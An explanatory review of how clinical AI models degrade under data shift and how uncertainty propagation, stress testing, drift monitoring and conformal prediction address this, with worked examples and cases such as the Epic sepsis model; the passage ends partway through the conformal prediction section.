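# Uncertainty propagation, drift detection and stress testing of clinical AI models across heterogeneous patient populations

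## Clinical AI pipelines and the ways their data change

A clinical AI model uses patterns in the records of earlier patients to estimate something about a current one, such as the chance that a scan shows a tumour or that an infection will turn dangerous. Hospitals use such models to read images, rank patients by risk and prompt staff to act. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how these systems lose accuracy, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 medical devices that use AI by March 2025. Models often lose accuracy because patients, equipment and clinical habits change while the model stays the same. Any difference between the data used to build a model and the data a hospital feeds it is called a shift, and a shift that develops over time after deployment is called drift.

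Three methods deal with this problem. Uncertainty propagation means calculating how much errors in a patient's data and in the model affect the final output. In a stress test, developers or hospitals run the model under deliberately altered conditions to see what makes it fail. Drift detection means comparing incoming data and results with earlier ones to see whether something has changed.

### From measurement to decision

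Most clinical models are one step in a pipeline, a sequence in which each step uses the output of an earlier one. For example, a hospital might run a deterioration score on its general wards. A nurse draws blood, and a laboratory analyser measures substances such as lactate, creatinine and potassium. Software copies the results into the patient's record. Not every patient gets every test, so a second program fills each gap with a typical value. The model uses the completed list to estimate the risk that the patient will die on the ward or need unplanned intensive care. If the risk is 20% or higher, the system sends a message to the nurse in charge, who decides whether to call a doctor.

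Suppose a patient has a lactate of 4 mmol/L, a warning sign, but nobody has measured it. The program fills in the ward's median, 1.5. The model then estimates the risk at 12%, instead of the 31% it would have given with the true lactate, and no alert goes out. A clinician can't tell from the 12% figure that it is based on a guess.

Real pipelines contain similar guesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes for sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection. Where the record held no entry for oxygen delivery, the software assumed that the patient was breathing room air. This assumption is misleading unless nurses record oxygen promptly.

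The deterioration score also has real counterparts. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically alerts a hospital's rapid response team. Inpatient deaths were lower and calls to the team more frequent with the system, but an association alone does not establish that the alerts prevented the deaths.

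### Measuring performance

Suppose that 10% of the imaginary hospital's patients deteriorate, so 100 in every 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of these patients for whom the score raises an alert. At 80%, it catches 80 and misses 20. Specificity is the share of the other 900 for whom it stays silent. At 90%, that makes 810 correct silences and 90 false alarms. Staff mostly experience a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are right. Here it is 80 out of 170, or 47%. In general

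PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) / [sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

so the PPV depends on how common the event is, even when sensitivity and specificity hold still.

| Event rate | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

All of these figures depend on the 20% threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely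 used commercial score much like the imaginary one, and obtained an AUROC of 0.79. Values for individual patient cohorts ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients well and still misstate every risk. If the hospital's software halved all the predicted risks, the AUROC would not change, but far fewer patients would have a predicted risk of at least 20%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which calibration worsened over time while the ranking stayed stable.

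The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, with y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Under the Brier score, a prediction of 20% scores 0.64 if the patient deteriorates and 0.04 if not, and lower scores are better. In the imaginary hospital, where the event rate is 10%, a model that predicts 10% for every patient would average 0.09, so a useful model has to score lower than that. In a hospital with a 5% event rate, a model that predicts 5% for every patient would average about 0.048. Comparing raw Brier scores between hospitals with different event rates is therefore risky.

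### Covariate shift, prevalence shift and concept drift

Here, x stands for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) is the frequency of the outcome, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, which is what the model estimates. Guan and colleagues define each type of shift by what changes and what stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of patient features, P(x), changes, but the probability of an outcome given those features, P(y|x), does not. For example, developers might train a model on elderly patients and a hospital might then use it on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic applying to both groups. If the model has learned P(y|x) correctly for the younger patients, its predicted risks remain correct. Its predictions are less reliable where the training data included few similar patients.

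A new scanner is the usual example of covariate shift, but it can also change P(y|x). *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. It cites a breast-screening model whose recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the model itself had not changed. The group classifies this as covariate drift. But if an update alters the brightness of every image, P(y|x) also changes, because a given pixel value no longer corresponds to the same tissue.

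Prevalence shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome, stays the same. Suppose a bad flu season doubles the imaginary hospital's event rate to 20%. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the PPV rises to 67%, but the model is no longer calibrated. The odds of deterioration before considering a patient's inputs have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds rise by that factor. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% now has a true risk of 36%.

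In concept drift P(y|x) changes, in the pure case with P(x) fixed. For example, a new treatment might halve the risk for every patient, whatever their blood results. The inputs do not change, so the score still raises 170 alerts per 1,000 patients, but only 40 of them are now correct and the PPV falls to 24%. If a prevalence shift lowered the event rate to the same 5%, alerts would drop to 135 and the PPV to 30%. A hospital could not distinguish the two shifts by event rate alone, and it would miss the effect of the new treatment if it monitored only its inputs.

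Real changes seldom belong to only one type. Flu raises the event rate, but it also brings in patients whose blood results differ from those of the usual deteriorating patient. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that relies on lactate. Doctors order the test when they are worried, so the order itself becomes a predictor. A policy of ordering lactate more often changes the inputs and also makes an order less predictive. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that the cause of a fall in performance cannot be identified from the fall alone, since all three types of change can produce one.

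The cumulative effect of ordinary change can be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares how a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 performed in that period and in 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms in the later period.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

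Even without any shift, a predicted risk can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, and training on more patients would not remove it. For example, two patients may have identical blood results, but one develops a clot in the lung that no test indicated. The unmeasured lactate also causes aleatoric uncertainty, although a blood test would resolve it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data or an imperfect model. If the records contained only a dozen dialysis patients, the score's estimate for the next one would be unreliable, but data from a thousand more would fix this.

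One common way to separate them is to train several versions of the model on different samples of the data and see how far they disagree. If version m gives risk pₘ and the average is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ

with the total uncertainty on the left, the aleatoric part first on the right and the epistemic part last. Suppose five versions give one patient 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32%, and another patient 5, 10, 30, 50 and 55%. Both average 30%, so both have a total of 0.21. The epistemic part is 0.0002 for the first patient and 0.041 for the second, about a fifth of the total. The method has a weakness that matters for everything to do with shift. Versions trained on the same hospital's records share its blind spots, and after a change of equipment they may all agree on the wrong answer.

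### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented failure of a widely used clinical model is that of Epic Systems' sepsis model, which turns a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Epic is an American company whose electronic record software has about 41% of the US inpatient market. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The developers used data from three health care organisations, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

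In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a retrospective study of 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18%). Of the patients flagged, 843 had sepsis, a PPV of 12%. Only 183 of those 843 had not received timely antibiotics, so there were 38 alerts for each patient whose care might have changed.

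University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces this gap to the outcome label, the record of who truly had sepsis and when. Drift does not explain most of it. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. A model built that way can score well by picking up signs that a clinician already suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for those made before any sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Sparser records early in a stay may explain part of the last drop, but a warning that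 comes after the doctor has acted is of little use.

The model's results also varied by hospital, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single study listed by Patel and colleagues. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

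Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on this version in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it on their own records (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). It outperformed the old version at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92.

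The sites still differed a great deal. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a hospital that borrowed a neighbour's threshold could get very different results. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC, 0.92, and a PPV of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of only 0.85 but a higher PPV, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. Results also still depend on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 from the same scores, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

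Patel and colleagues put the pooled AUROC of Epic's sepsis model at 0.65. Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models. That is a fair point, but Wong and colleagues report that, by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

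### Propagation, stress tests and drift detection in practice

For the patient whose lactate nobody measured, uncertainty propagation would replace the single filled-in value with the range of values such a patient might have and run the model on each. The output might then be a risk of 7 to 35% instead of 12%, and a nurse who sees that range can order the test. The lactate range comes from past patients, so it can be wrong after a shift in the data.

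A stress test of the same score could start from 1,000 old records. The hospital could delete every lactate value and count how many of the 80 previously caught cases the score still catches, add a constant error to the potassium readings, or repeat the test with another hospital's patients. It should also check each patient group separately, since a good average can hide a group for whom the model fails. Testers can try only the changes they think of, and few people in 2019 would have thought to test how a sepsis model would perform during a coronavirus pandemic.

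Monitoring after deployment is the only protection against changes of that kind, but few devices come with a plan for it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first Epic model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The model raised alerts for 9% of patients a day before the first case, 15% two weeks after it and 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. A daily count of alerts would have revealed the change early, even if no one knew which patients had sepsis. But it could not have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so more of them may well have needed attention.

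## How uncertainty passes from one stage of a pipeline to the next

Most stages of a clinical pipeline pass on a single output, such as a lactate reading, an image or the outline of a tumour, without recording how uncertain it is. This is why the patient with the unmeasured lactate received an estimated risk of 12% and no alert. Uncertainty propagation carries the uncertainty from earlier stages through to the final answer, where it combines with the uncertainty that the last stage adds.

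### The law of total variance

In a two-stage pipeline, the raw data z might be a scanner's measurements, x the image that the first stage makes from them, and y the brain volume that the second stage estimates from the image. Several images are possible for the same measurements, and several volumes are possible for the same image. The second stage receives only x, so z affects its estimate only through x.

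For any one image, the definition of variance (the square of the standard deviation) gives

E[y²|x] = Var(y|x) + (E[y|x])²

where E stands for an average. Averaging this over all the images that are possible given z yields

E[y²|z] = E[Var(y|x)] + E[(E[y|x])²]

To get the variance of y given z, subtract the square of its mean, E[y|z], from both sides. That mean is itself the average of E[y|x] over the possible images. The last term therefore becomes the average of a squared quantity minus the square of its average, which is the variance of E[y|x]. The result is the law of total variance:

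Var(y|z) = Var(E[y|x]) + E[Var(y|x)]

The first term on the right is the inherited uncertainty. It measures how far the second stage's best estimate moves as the image varies. The second term is the added uncertainty, the average amount that would remain even if the first stage produced a perfect image.

Suppose two images are equally likely. The second stage estimates 1,000 ml from one and 1,040 ml from the other, each with a standard deviation of 20 ml. Both estimates lie 20 ml from their mean, so the inherited variance is 400 ml². The variance added by the second stage is also 400 ml², so the total is 800 ml², which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 28 ml. Adding the two standard deviations directly would overstate the total at 40 ml.

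For a yes-or-no outcome with risk p, Var(y|x) is p(1 − p). The law then becomes the earlier formula for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, with possible inputs in place of versions of the model.

The split matters because reducing one term may not reduce the other. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) applies it to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans that skip some measurements to save time. The measurements determine one part of the image, and a model fills in the rest. As the measurement noise falls to zero, so does the inherited term, but the ambiguity about the part the model fills in remains.

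### Linear approximation

When the second stage is a smooth formula f, its slope gives the inherited part directly. Near the measured value, a small error in x changes the output by roughly the slope times the error, so

standard deviation of f(x) ≈ |slope| × standard deviation of x

Suppose that the deterioration score is a logistic regression, in which each extra mmol/L of lactate raises the logarithm of the odds by a coefficient b. The slope of the risk p is then p(1 − p)b. Take a patient with a risk of 0.30, a coefficient of 0.5 and an analyser whose error has a standard deviation of 0.6 mmol/L:

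0.30 × 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.063

The lactate error alone gives the 30% risk a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points and a 95% range of 18 to 42%. Putting the two ends of the lactate range directly into the logistic formula gives 19 to 44%, so the approximation is good here. There is about a 4% chance that the true lactate would put this patient below the 20% alert threshold. For a patient with a 3% risk, the same error would give a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, because the logistic curve is flatter there.

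If developers trained the score on readings from the same kind of analyser, its 30% estimate already averages over that analyser's errors, and about 30% of such patients will deteriorate. The 0.063 then describes how far a more exact measurement might move the estimate.

With several inputs, the combined uncertainty also depends on how their errors are correlated. If an error in creatinine contributes a standard deviation of 0.04 and is independent of the lactate error, the combined standard deviation is √(0.063² + 0.04²) = 0.075. If a diluted blood sample lowers both readings, the errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation rises to 0.090.

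The linear approximation fails when the input is very uncertain or the formula has jumps. Suppose nobody has measured the lactate and its plausible values have a standard deviation of 2 mmol/L. The linear method gives a 95% range of −11% to 71%, which includes impossible negative risks, while the logistic formula gives 6% to 75%. A decision tree that splits only on whether lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L has a slope of zero everywhere except at that threshold, so the linear method would show no inherited uncertainty.

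### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling draws many possible values of x, runs the second stage on each and measures the spread of the results. It needs no slopes and works for decision trees, neural networks and even chains of language models, whose stages exchange text. The drawback is computing time. With T samples, the relative error in the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2T) for roughly normal results, or 16% for 20 samples and 4% for 256.

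Feiner, Menten and colleagues (2023), in *Propagation and Attribution of Uncertainty in Medical Imaging Pipelines*, applied this to MRI pipelines built from two neural networks. An MRI scanner does not photograph the body. It records the image's spatial frequencies, and a computer converts them into a picture. Skipping most of these measurements makes the scan faster and the picture more ambiguous. At an acceleration factor of 8, the scanner collects about an eighth of the data. The method has four steps:

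1. The first network reconstructs the image and outputs two values for every pixel, a mean and a variance.
2. The computer draws T possible images by picking each pixel at random from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Feiner and colleagues used 8 images per scan in training and 256 in testing.
3. The second network processes each image and outputs an estimate ŷₜ together with its own variance Δₜ.
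4. The average of the estimates, ȳ, is the final answer, and the law of total variance gives its uncertainty:

Var(y|z) ≈ [1/(T − 1)] Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)² + (1/T) Σ Δₜ

The first term is inherited from the reconstruction, and the second is the average variance that the second network adds.

For classification, such as telling a left knee from a right one, the method replaces variance with entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the separate predictions is the added part. The difference between them, known as mutual information, is the inherited part. For example, if the predicted probability of a left knee is 90% for one image and 50% for another, the average is 70%, with an entropy of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). The separate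 entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, which average 0.51, so the inherited part is 0.10.

The knee experiment used 199 test images. The brain experiments used 818 scans, a fifth of them for testing, with artificially noisy and incomplete measurements. One network estimated brain volume and another predicted the patient's sex. In the table, the brain-volume figures are standard deviations, so their squares approximately add up, while the entropies add up directly.

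| Task and acceleration | Inherited | Added | Total | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume, 2× | 22.0 ml | 59.9 ml | 64.2 ml | 12% of variance |
| Brain volume, 8× | 24.6 ml | 65.6 ml | 70.4 ml | 12% of variance |
| Knee side, 4× | 0.0032 | 0.0163 | 0.0195 | 16% of entropy |
| Knee side, 64× | 0.0174 | 0.0520 | 0.0693 | 25% of entropy |
| Patient's sex, 2× | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.116 | 45% of entropy |
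| Patient's sex, 8× | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.130 | 52% of entropy |

Faster scans raised the uncertainty passed on from reconstruction in all three tasks, but its share of the total depended heavily on the second stage. Reconstruction accounted for about half of the uncertainty about a patient's sex but only an eighth of the variance in the brain volume estimate, although both tasks used the same collection of scans. A hospital could use these figures to decide what to improve. At 8× acceleration, perfect images would cut the standard deviation of the brain volume estimate only from 70 to 66 ml, so a better volume network would help more. The knee task was so easy that accuracy fell only from 99.2% at 4× to 96.7% at 64×.

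Feiner and colleagues acknowledge three limits. First, the method draws each pixel independently, but real reconstruction errors affect whole regions. If a volume depends on the sum of 10,000 pixels, independent errors largely cancel, and the error in the sum is only 100 times that of one pixel. If every pixel shared the same error, the error in the sum would be 10,000 times that of one pixel. The method may therefore considerably understate the inherited part of the uncertainty.

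Second, the calculation covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so it leaves out uncertainty from what either network failed to learn from its training data. Third, the result is uncalibrated. The paper's figures suggest that the predicted uncertainty is too low. The root-mean-square error in brain volume was 79 ml at 2× and 84 ml at 8×, compared with predicted standard deviations of 64 and 70 ml.

### Sampling whole images and deciding when to stop a scan

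A generative model can produce whole plausible images rather than separate pixels, so it can capture how errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated. *CUTE-MRI* (Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues, 2025) used such a model to decide when an MRI scan has collected enough data. After each batch of measurements, the system generates 20 possible images. A second network outlines the relevant anatomy in each, and a formula turns the outlines into a clinical measure, either the volume of cartilage behind the kneecap or the heart's ejection fraction (the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat). The scan stops when the range of results narrows to 0.5 cm³ for cartilage or 15 percentage points for the ejection fraction.

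The raw ranges were far too narrow. If the errors were normally distributed and the standard deviation was correct, a range of one standard deviation either side of the estimate would contain the true value in 68% of patients. It did so in only 18% for knees and 20% for hearts. As a result, the system stopped every knee scan at the first opportunity, at 32× acceleration, with an average error of 0.91 cm³.

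One likely reason follows from the law of total variance. The outlining network produces a single outline per image, so the spread of the 20 results contains only the inherited term and omits the added term, which made up most of the variance in the brain-volume experiment. The network had also trained only on images from complete scans, so the reconstructions differed from its training data.

Fischer and colleagues then widened the ranges by a factor calculated from patients with known answers, a technique called conformal prediction. Knee scans now stopped at 4.35× on average, and the error fell to 0.42 cm³. The error in ejection fraction fell from 16.5 to 5.9 points. Coverage rose to 61% for knees and 86% for hearts, still short of the 90% target. Fischer and colleagues suspect that the test patients differed from those used to calculate the factor. The factor also came from only ten knee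 patients and five heart patients, and the method's formula requires at least nine for a 90% guarantee.

Passing several possible outputs from one stage to the next can also improve the final decision. *Leveraging Uncertainties in Medical Prediction Systems* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Tübingen, reports that glaucoma diagnosis became more accurate and robust when the system averaged over many plausible outlines instead of using one.

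### Uncertainty maps as extra input

Another approach is to give the next network a map of the first network's uncertainty and let it learn how to use the map. Mehta, Christinck and colleagues (2021) tested this in three pipelines in *Propagating Uncertainty Across Cascaded Medical Imaging Tasks for Improved Deep Learning Inference*. The first pipeline detected multiple sclerosis lesions in 1,073 patients. In the second, one network synthesised a missing type of brain scan and the next outlined the tumour. The third outlined the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and then predicted scores on cognitive tests.

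Mehta and colleagues made the uncertainty map by running the first network 20 times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or by training five copies from different random starting points (a deep ensemble). The map showed how much the outputs varied at each point in the image. The second network received the original scan, the first network's average output and the map. The researchers trained it on scans they had not used to train the first network, because a network is usually overconfident about its own training cases.

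The maps improved results in all three pipelines. The reported gain is 1–5% in the paper's summary and 2–12% in its detailed comparison. In one patient, the synthetic scan contained a false bright spot inside a ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain. Without the map, the second network labelled the spot as swollen brain tissue, which cannot occur there. The map marked the spot as uncertain, and the network that received it avoided the mistake. The multiple sclerosis pipeline had no significance test because each training run took about four days.

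This approach aims to improve the final answer, while Feiner and colleagues aim to state accurately how uncertain that answer is. They point out that passing a map to the second network does not show how much of the final uncertainty comes from each stage. The second network also learns to respond to one particular kind of map, so replacing the first network may mean retraining the second.

In *GRC-ProbNet*, Shah, Todd and colleagues (2026) found that the uncertainty map which best marks the first stage's mistakes may not be the best one to pass to the next stage. Their pipeline outlines seven structures in a CT scan of the heart, measures them and predicts whether the patient has cardiovascular disease. Five copies of the outlining network produced maps of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On six test scans, the epistemic map had the weakest correlation with actual outlining errors,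 at 0.41, compared with 0.52 for the total map and 0.51 for the aleatoric map. But adding the average epistemic uncertainty of each structure to the measurements gave the highest AUROC for diagnosis, 0.929, compared with 0.927 for total uncertainty and 0.913 for the original pipeline without uncertainty.

Shah and colleagues suggest that total uncertainty predicts outlining errors well but disease poorly because the edges of heart structures are blurred in healthy and sick people alike. They also suggest that unusual anatomy may cause more disagreement between the copies. The evidence is thin, because the diagnostic test included only 40 patients and the AUROC's standard deviation across test runs was 0.085 to 0.13, several times the gain. Replacing the seven averages with one for the whole heart reduced the AUROC to 0.858.

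*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 1,466 training cases and 236 test cases of glioma, a type of brain tumour. The network outlines the tumour and predicts its grade and two genetic features that guide treatment, IDH mutation and 1p/19q co-deletion. Its uncertainty about the outline was higher for a randomly chosen bad outline than for a randomly chosen good one 95% of the time. The table gives the same kind of probability for errors in the diagnosis.

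| Prediction | Share wrong | Diagnostic uncertainty | Outline uncertainty | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Tumour grade | 29% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Uncertainty about the outline was therefore a sign that the diagnosis might be wrong, but a weaker one than the network's uncertainty about the diagnosis itself, and combining the two brought no consistent benefit. The diagnostic part of the glioma network shares internal features with the outlining part but never receives the finished outline, so the network is not a strict pipeline. A system that measured the outline directly might depend on it more. Both studies still suggest choosing an uncertainty measure by testing it on the final decision.

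### Missing values in patient records

In patient records, the uncertain input is often a value that nobody measured. Multiple imputation applies Monte Carlo sampling to this case. It fills each gap several times, each time with a random draw from the values that are plausible given the patient's other data. For the patient with the missing lactate, five draws might be 0.8, 1.2, 1.8, 2.9 and 4.3 mmol/L, and the score would return risks of 9, 11, 14, 21 and 34%. Their average is 18%. Filling in the ward median gave 12%, because a single typical value does not account for the minority of patients whose lactate is high. Two of the five risks also exceed the alert threshold.

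Developers use the same technique when they build a model from incomplete records. They create m completed copies of the data, fit the model to each and pool the results with formulas that the statistician Donald Rubin devised. The pooled estimate is the average of the m estimates. If W is the average of their squared standard errors and B is the variance between the estimates, the total variance is

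T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

This is the law of total variance again. W is the uncertainty that would remain with complete records, B is the uncertainty added by the missing values, and the factor 1 + 1/m corrects for using only a few copies. Suppose five copies give lactate coefficients of 0.44, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56, each with a standard error of 0.05. The pooled coefficient is 0.50, W is 0.0025 and B is 0.00225. T is then 0.0025 + 1.2 × 0.00225 = 0.0052, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.072. A developer who filled the gaps only once would report a standard error of 0.05 and overstate the coefficient's precision.

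Multiple imputation normally assumes that, among patients with the same recorded data, those with and without a lactate test have similar lactate levels. Hospital records often violate this assumption because doctors order the test for patients who worry them, so untested patients are probably healthier than their imputed values suggest. The assumption can also hold at one hospital and fail at another, depending on which patients doctors test.

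### Risks that change when a model is refitted

The calculations for lactate treated the model as exact, but a different sample of patients would have produced different coefficients and therefore a different risk for the same patient. Developers use the bootstrap to measure this variation. They draw N patients at random with replacement from a data set of N, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refit the model. Repeating this several hundred times gives each patient several hundred predicted risks, and the spread of those risks estimates epistemic uncertainty.

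In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) use simulated data to show how sample size affects the uncertainty of a person's estimated risk. When they built a model from only 50 or 100 patients, the plausible risks for one person could range from almost 0 to almost 100%. This range narrowed as the sample grew to 5,000. Ranges are wider for patients with rare combinations of characteristics, so a model that is precise for most people can still give very uncertain estimates for a minority group.

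Uncertainty in the model can even change the best single estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted formula gives 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%, so by that estimate he would not choose a biopsy. The choice matters little in a case this close, because a 5% threshold means he considers both options about equally good at that risk.

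A wide range of predicted risk matters most when it includes the decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. A patient whose range is 30 to 95% would get the same prescription at either end, because the whole range is above 10%. A range of 5 to 30% is much narrower but leaves the decision open, because it includes the threshold.

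Neural networks are also unstable because their training starts from random values and processes patients in random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated this instability from the instability caused by sampling different patients. They trained each type of model 100 times on different samples of patients, and another 100 times on identical data with only the random settings changed. For each patient, they calculated the width of the range that held the middle 95% of predicted risks. They also calculated a flip rate, the share of pairs of models whose predictions for the patient fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. If 20 of the 100 models put a patient above the threshold and 80 below, 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs are split, a flip rate of about 32%.

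On simulated data with 5,000 training patients, every type of model had an accuracy of 74.0 or 74.1%, from a logistic regression with 6 parameters to a neural network with 33,841. But the neural networks' risk estimates for individuals were much less stable. On both the simulated data and records of patients with heart attacks, changing only the random settings could alter a patient's estimated risk about as much as training on different patients. Two hospitals could therefore train the same network on the same records and treat the same patient differently. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports that models for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis also had similar overall performance but gave individuals very different risks.

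Averaging the predictions of many refitted models reduces the instability but requires running all of them. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead uses resampled patients during training to make a single model more stable. When models are equally accurate, Miller and Blume recommend choosing the more stable one.

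A hospital can combine this uncertainty with that of the missing lactate by pairing each sampled lactate value with a randomly chosen bootstrap model. The spread of the resulting risks then reflects both, but it still does not account for a shift.

### The clinician as the last stage

In most pipelines a clinician makes the final decision, and showing them the uncertainty can change what they do. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) studied this in radiotherapy for prostate cancer in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*. Before treatment, an oncologist checks the outlines of the prostate, which the radiation should hit, and the rectum, which it should spare. Ten networks, trained on overlapping subsets of 434 patients, produced the outlines, and a coloured map showed how much the networks disagreed at each point.

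Four experienced oncologists corrected the outlines for 35 patients without the map, then corrected the same original outlines with it at least four weeks later. For three of them, the median time per patient fell by 0.7, 1 and 2 minutes, or 14 to 33%. The fourth estimated seven minutes both times.

With the uncertainty map, the main change for the prostate was in the areas of lowest uncertainty, where the networks agreed. The oncologists altered half as many points there as before. Rogowski and colleagues had expected the map to draw attention to uncertain areas. There was no clear trend for the rectum. The oncologist who did not find the map useful had the largest change in ratings and was less confident in the final outlines of both organs.

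The map always came second, so some of the change may be due to practice or to the oncologists' normal day-to-day variation. The study also had no independent standard for the correct outline, so it can't show whether the missing corrections were unnecessary or the oncologists had become too trusting. The outlines were good to begin with, which limits the harm in either case. The risk would be greater if a shift led all ten networks to make the same mistake. The map would then mark the wrong edge as certain, and the oncologists might be less likely to correct it than without a map.

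## Prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage

Ranges that a pipeline produces by sampling or refitting can be far too narrow, as Fischer and colleagues found with knee scans. They widened the ranges using conformal prediction, which sets the width from the model's errors on earlier patients. This method works with any model, even a poor one, and guarantees a chosen level of coverage as long as new and earlier patients are statistically exchangeable.

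### Split conformal prediction

The most common version needs a calibration set: patients with known outcomes whom the developers did not use for training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure for a target coverage of 1 − α:

1. Choose a score that is large when the model is badly wrong. For brain volume, this can be the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the estimate and y the true volume.
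2. Calculate the score for each of the n calibration patients.
3. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, report every value of y whose score would be at most q. With the absolute error, this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

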